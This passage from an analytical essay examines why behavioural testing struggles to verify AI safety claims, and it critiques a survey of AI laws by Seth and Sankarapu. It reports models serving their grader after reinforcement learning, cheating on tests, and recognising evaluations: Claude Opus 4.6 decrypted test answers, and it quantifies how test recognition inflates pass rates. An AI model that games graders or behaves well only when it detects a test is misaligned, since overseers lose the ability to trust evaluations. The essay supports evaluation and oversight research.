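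The method also produced the expected result on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so these percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The comparison on broken promises also covers only two checkpoints, with about 300 runs for each figure. The results are still strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to serve its grader, which a developer needs to know before training the next model for longer.

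This evidence depends on comparing the model with earlier versions of itself, so neither a description of the finished product nor query access to the released model would have supplied it. An overseer would need permission to retrain the checkpoints, which are missing from the EU's 2026 list.

### Tests that the model recognises

Every method that relies on a model's behaviour is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test, decrypted the answers and used them. The article also cites an earlier study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at telling tests from real tasks when working as an agent. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

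Models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues include a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faces a conflict between what a grader wants and what users want. It identifies the conflict as a test and writes the code that users prefer. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

The effect on test statistics can be large. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

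*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the model recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it would pass them however it behaves elsewhere. Only about 30 tests are then informative, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

| Share of 3,000 tests that the model recognises | Informative tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
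|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| All | 0 | None |

A developer could truthfully report "no failures in 3,000 tests" in every row. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the developer would need to run about 300,000 to bring the bound back to 0.1%. Making the tests realistic enough that the model recognises only 90% would help as much as running ten times as many.

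Even the 9.5% bound may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the 30 unrecognised tests resemble the situations that matter. A convincing test of everyday office work is probably easier to build than one of a rare chance to escape supervision. But a model may also mistake real work for a test and behave well there, in which case it fails less often in use than the bound suggests.

Developers are trying to make tests more convincing. Anthropic gave its auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code instead of letting it invent them. In audits for cheating, this raised the agent's average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. Recognising the less realistic tests may have had little effect on cheating, or the improved tests may still not have been convincing enough to make a difference.

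### A survey of what laws ask for

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI laws and guidelines increasingly depend on claims that no behavioural test can verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the access its evidence would require with the access outside evaluators usually get. They coded each one green if evaluators could check its claims, amber if evaluators could do so with special arrangements, and red if evaluators would need access they do not have.

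Only Singapore's testing framework was rated partly green. Sixteen instruments were amber, and the table marks three as red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. The text gives a total of four red rows, apparently because it lists SB 1047 twice.

The coding has more serious problems. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts. They write that SB 53, one of those four, has no civil penalties, but it allows fines. They also count a United Arab Emirates strategy among the instruments adopted after 2019, although their reference list dates it to 2017.

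SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk have the same access code (queries plus documents), but SB 53 is rated red and the AI Act's rules amber. Under the stated method, the same code should normally give the same colour. SB 53 is red because Seth and Sankarapu read it as requiring developers to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. The law instead requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply while admitting that it cannot rule out a hidden objective.

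The AI Act row is also out of date, because the Commission can now request a model's weights. This makes the survey a poor guide to how many laws require something impossible. The argument about hidden objectives is sound and does not depend on the survey.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that many claims about a model can be verified without internal access. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias, checking robustness to particular inputs, and showing that a model has a certain ability. For example, one successful demonstration is enough to show that a model can write working malware. These claims cover much of what regulators want to know.

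Another reply is that internal access can't prove the absence of a hidden objective either. When a probe raises no alarm, this shows only that it didn't detect the kind of deception in its training examples. Newer tools have a similar weakness. Anthropic (2026) developed one that describes a model's activations in words, and used it when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A second component tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. This is a useful check that the description carries information, but a description can help with reconstruction and still mislead a reader about what the model is pursuing.

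Anthropic had far deeper access to its own models than any regulator, but its audits before release did not alert it to the behaviour behind the 2026 incidents. Anthropic later searched its training process for the source of the biased reasoning in the worst case but could not identify a single root cause.

Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not ready to prove absence. They propose a voluntary trial in which developers would supply three kinds of internal evidence for a claim:

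- a probe that predicts when the behaviour will occur
- an experiment that disables parts of the model and measures the effect on the behaviour
- a comparison showing that the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training

An outside evaluator would reproduce the results on secure hardware without seeing the weights. Using three kinds of evidence makes sense because a quirk that causes errors in a probe may not affect the other two.

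But the trial covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help with biological weapons. An evaluator can already test such claims fairly well by querying the model, unless the model recognises that it is being tested. The claim that a model has no hidden objective does not have this form, so even a successful trial would not check it, although it is the hardest claim to verify.

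Regulators can also require safeguards that limit the damage whatever a model's objectives are, such as isolating it from the internet and having people approve risky actions. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this addresses a different question, since it protects people only as long as the safeguards work. They are right, but safeguards are much easier to inspect than objectives. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake, and an overseer could have found it without knowing Claude's objectives.
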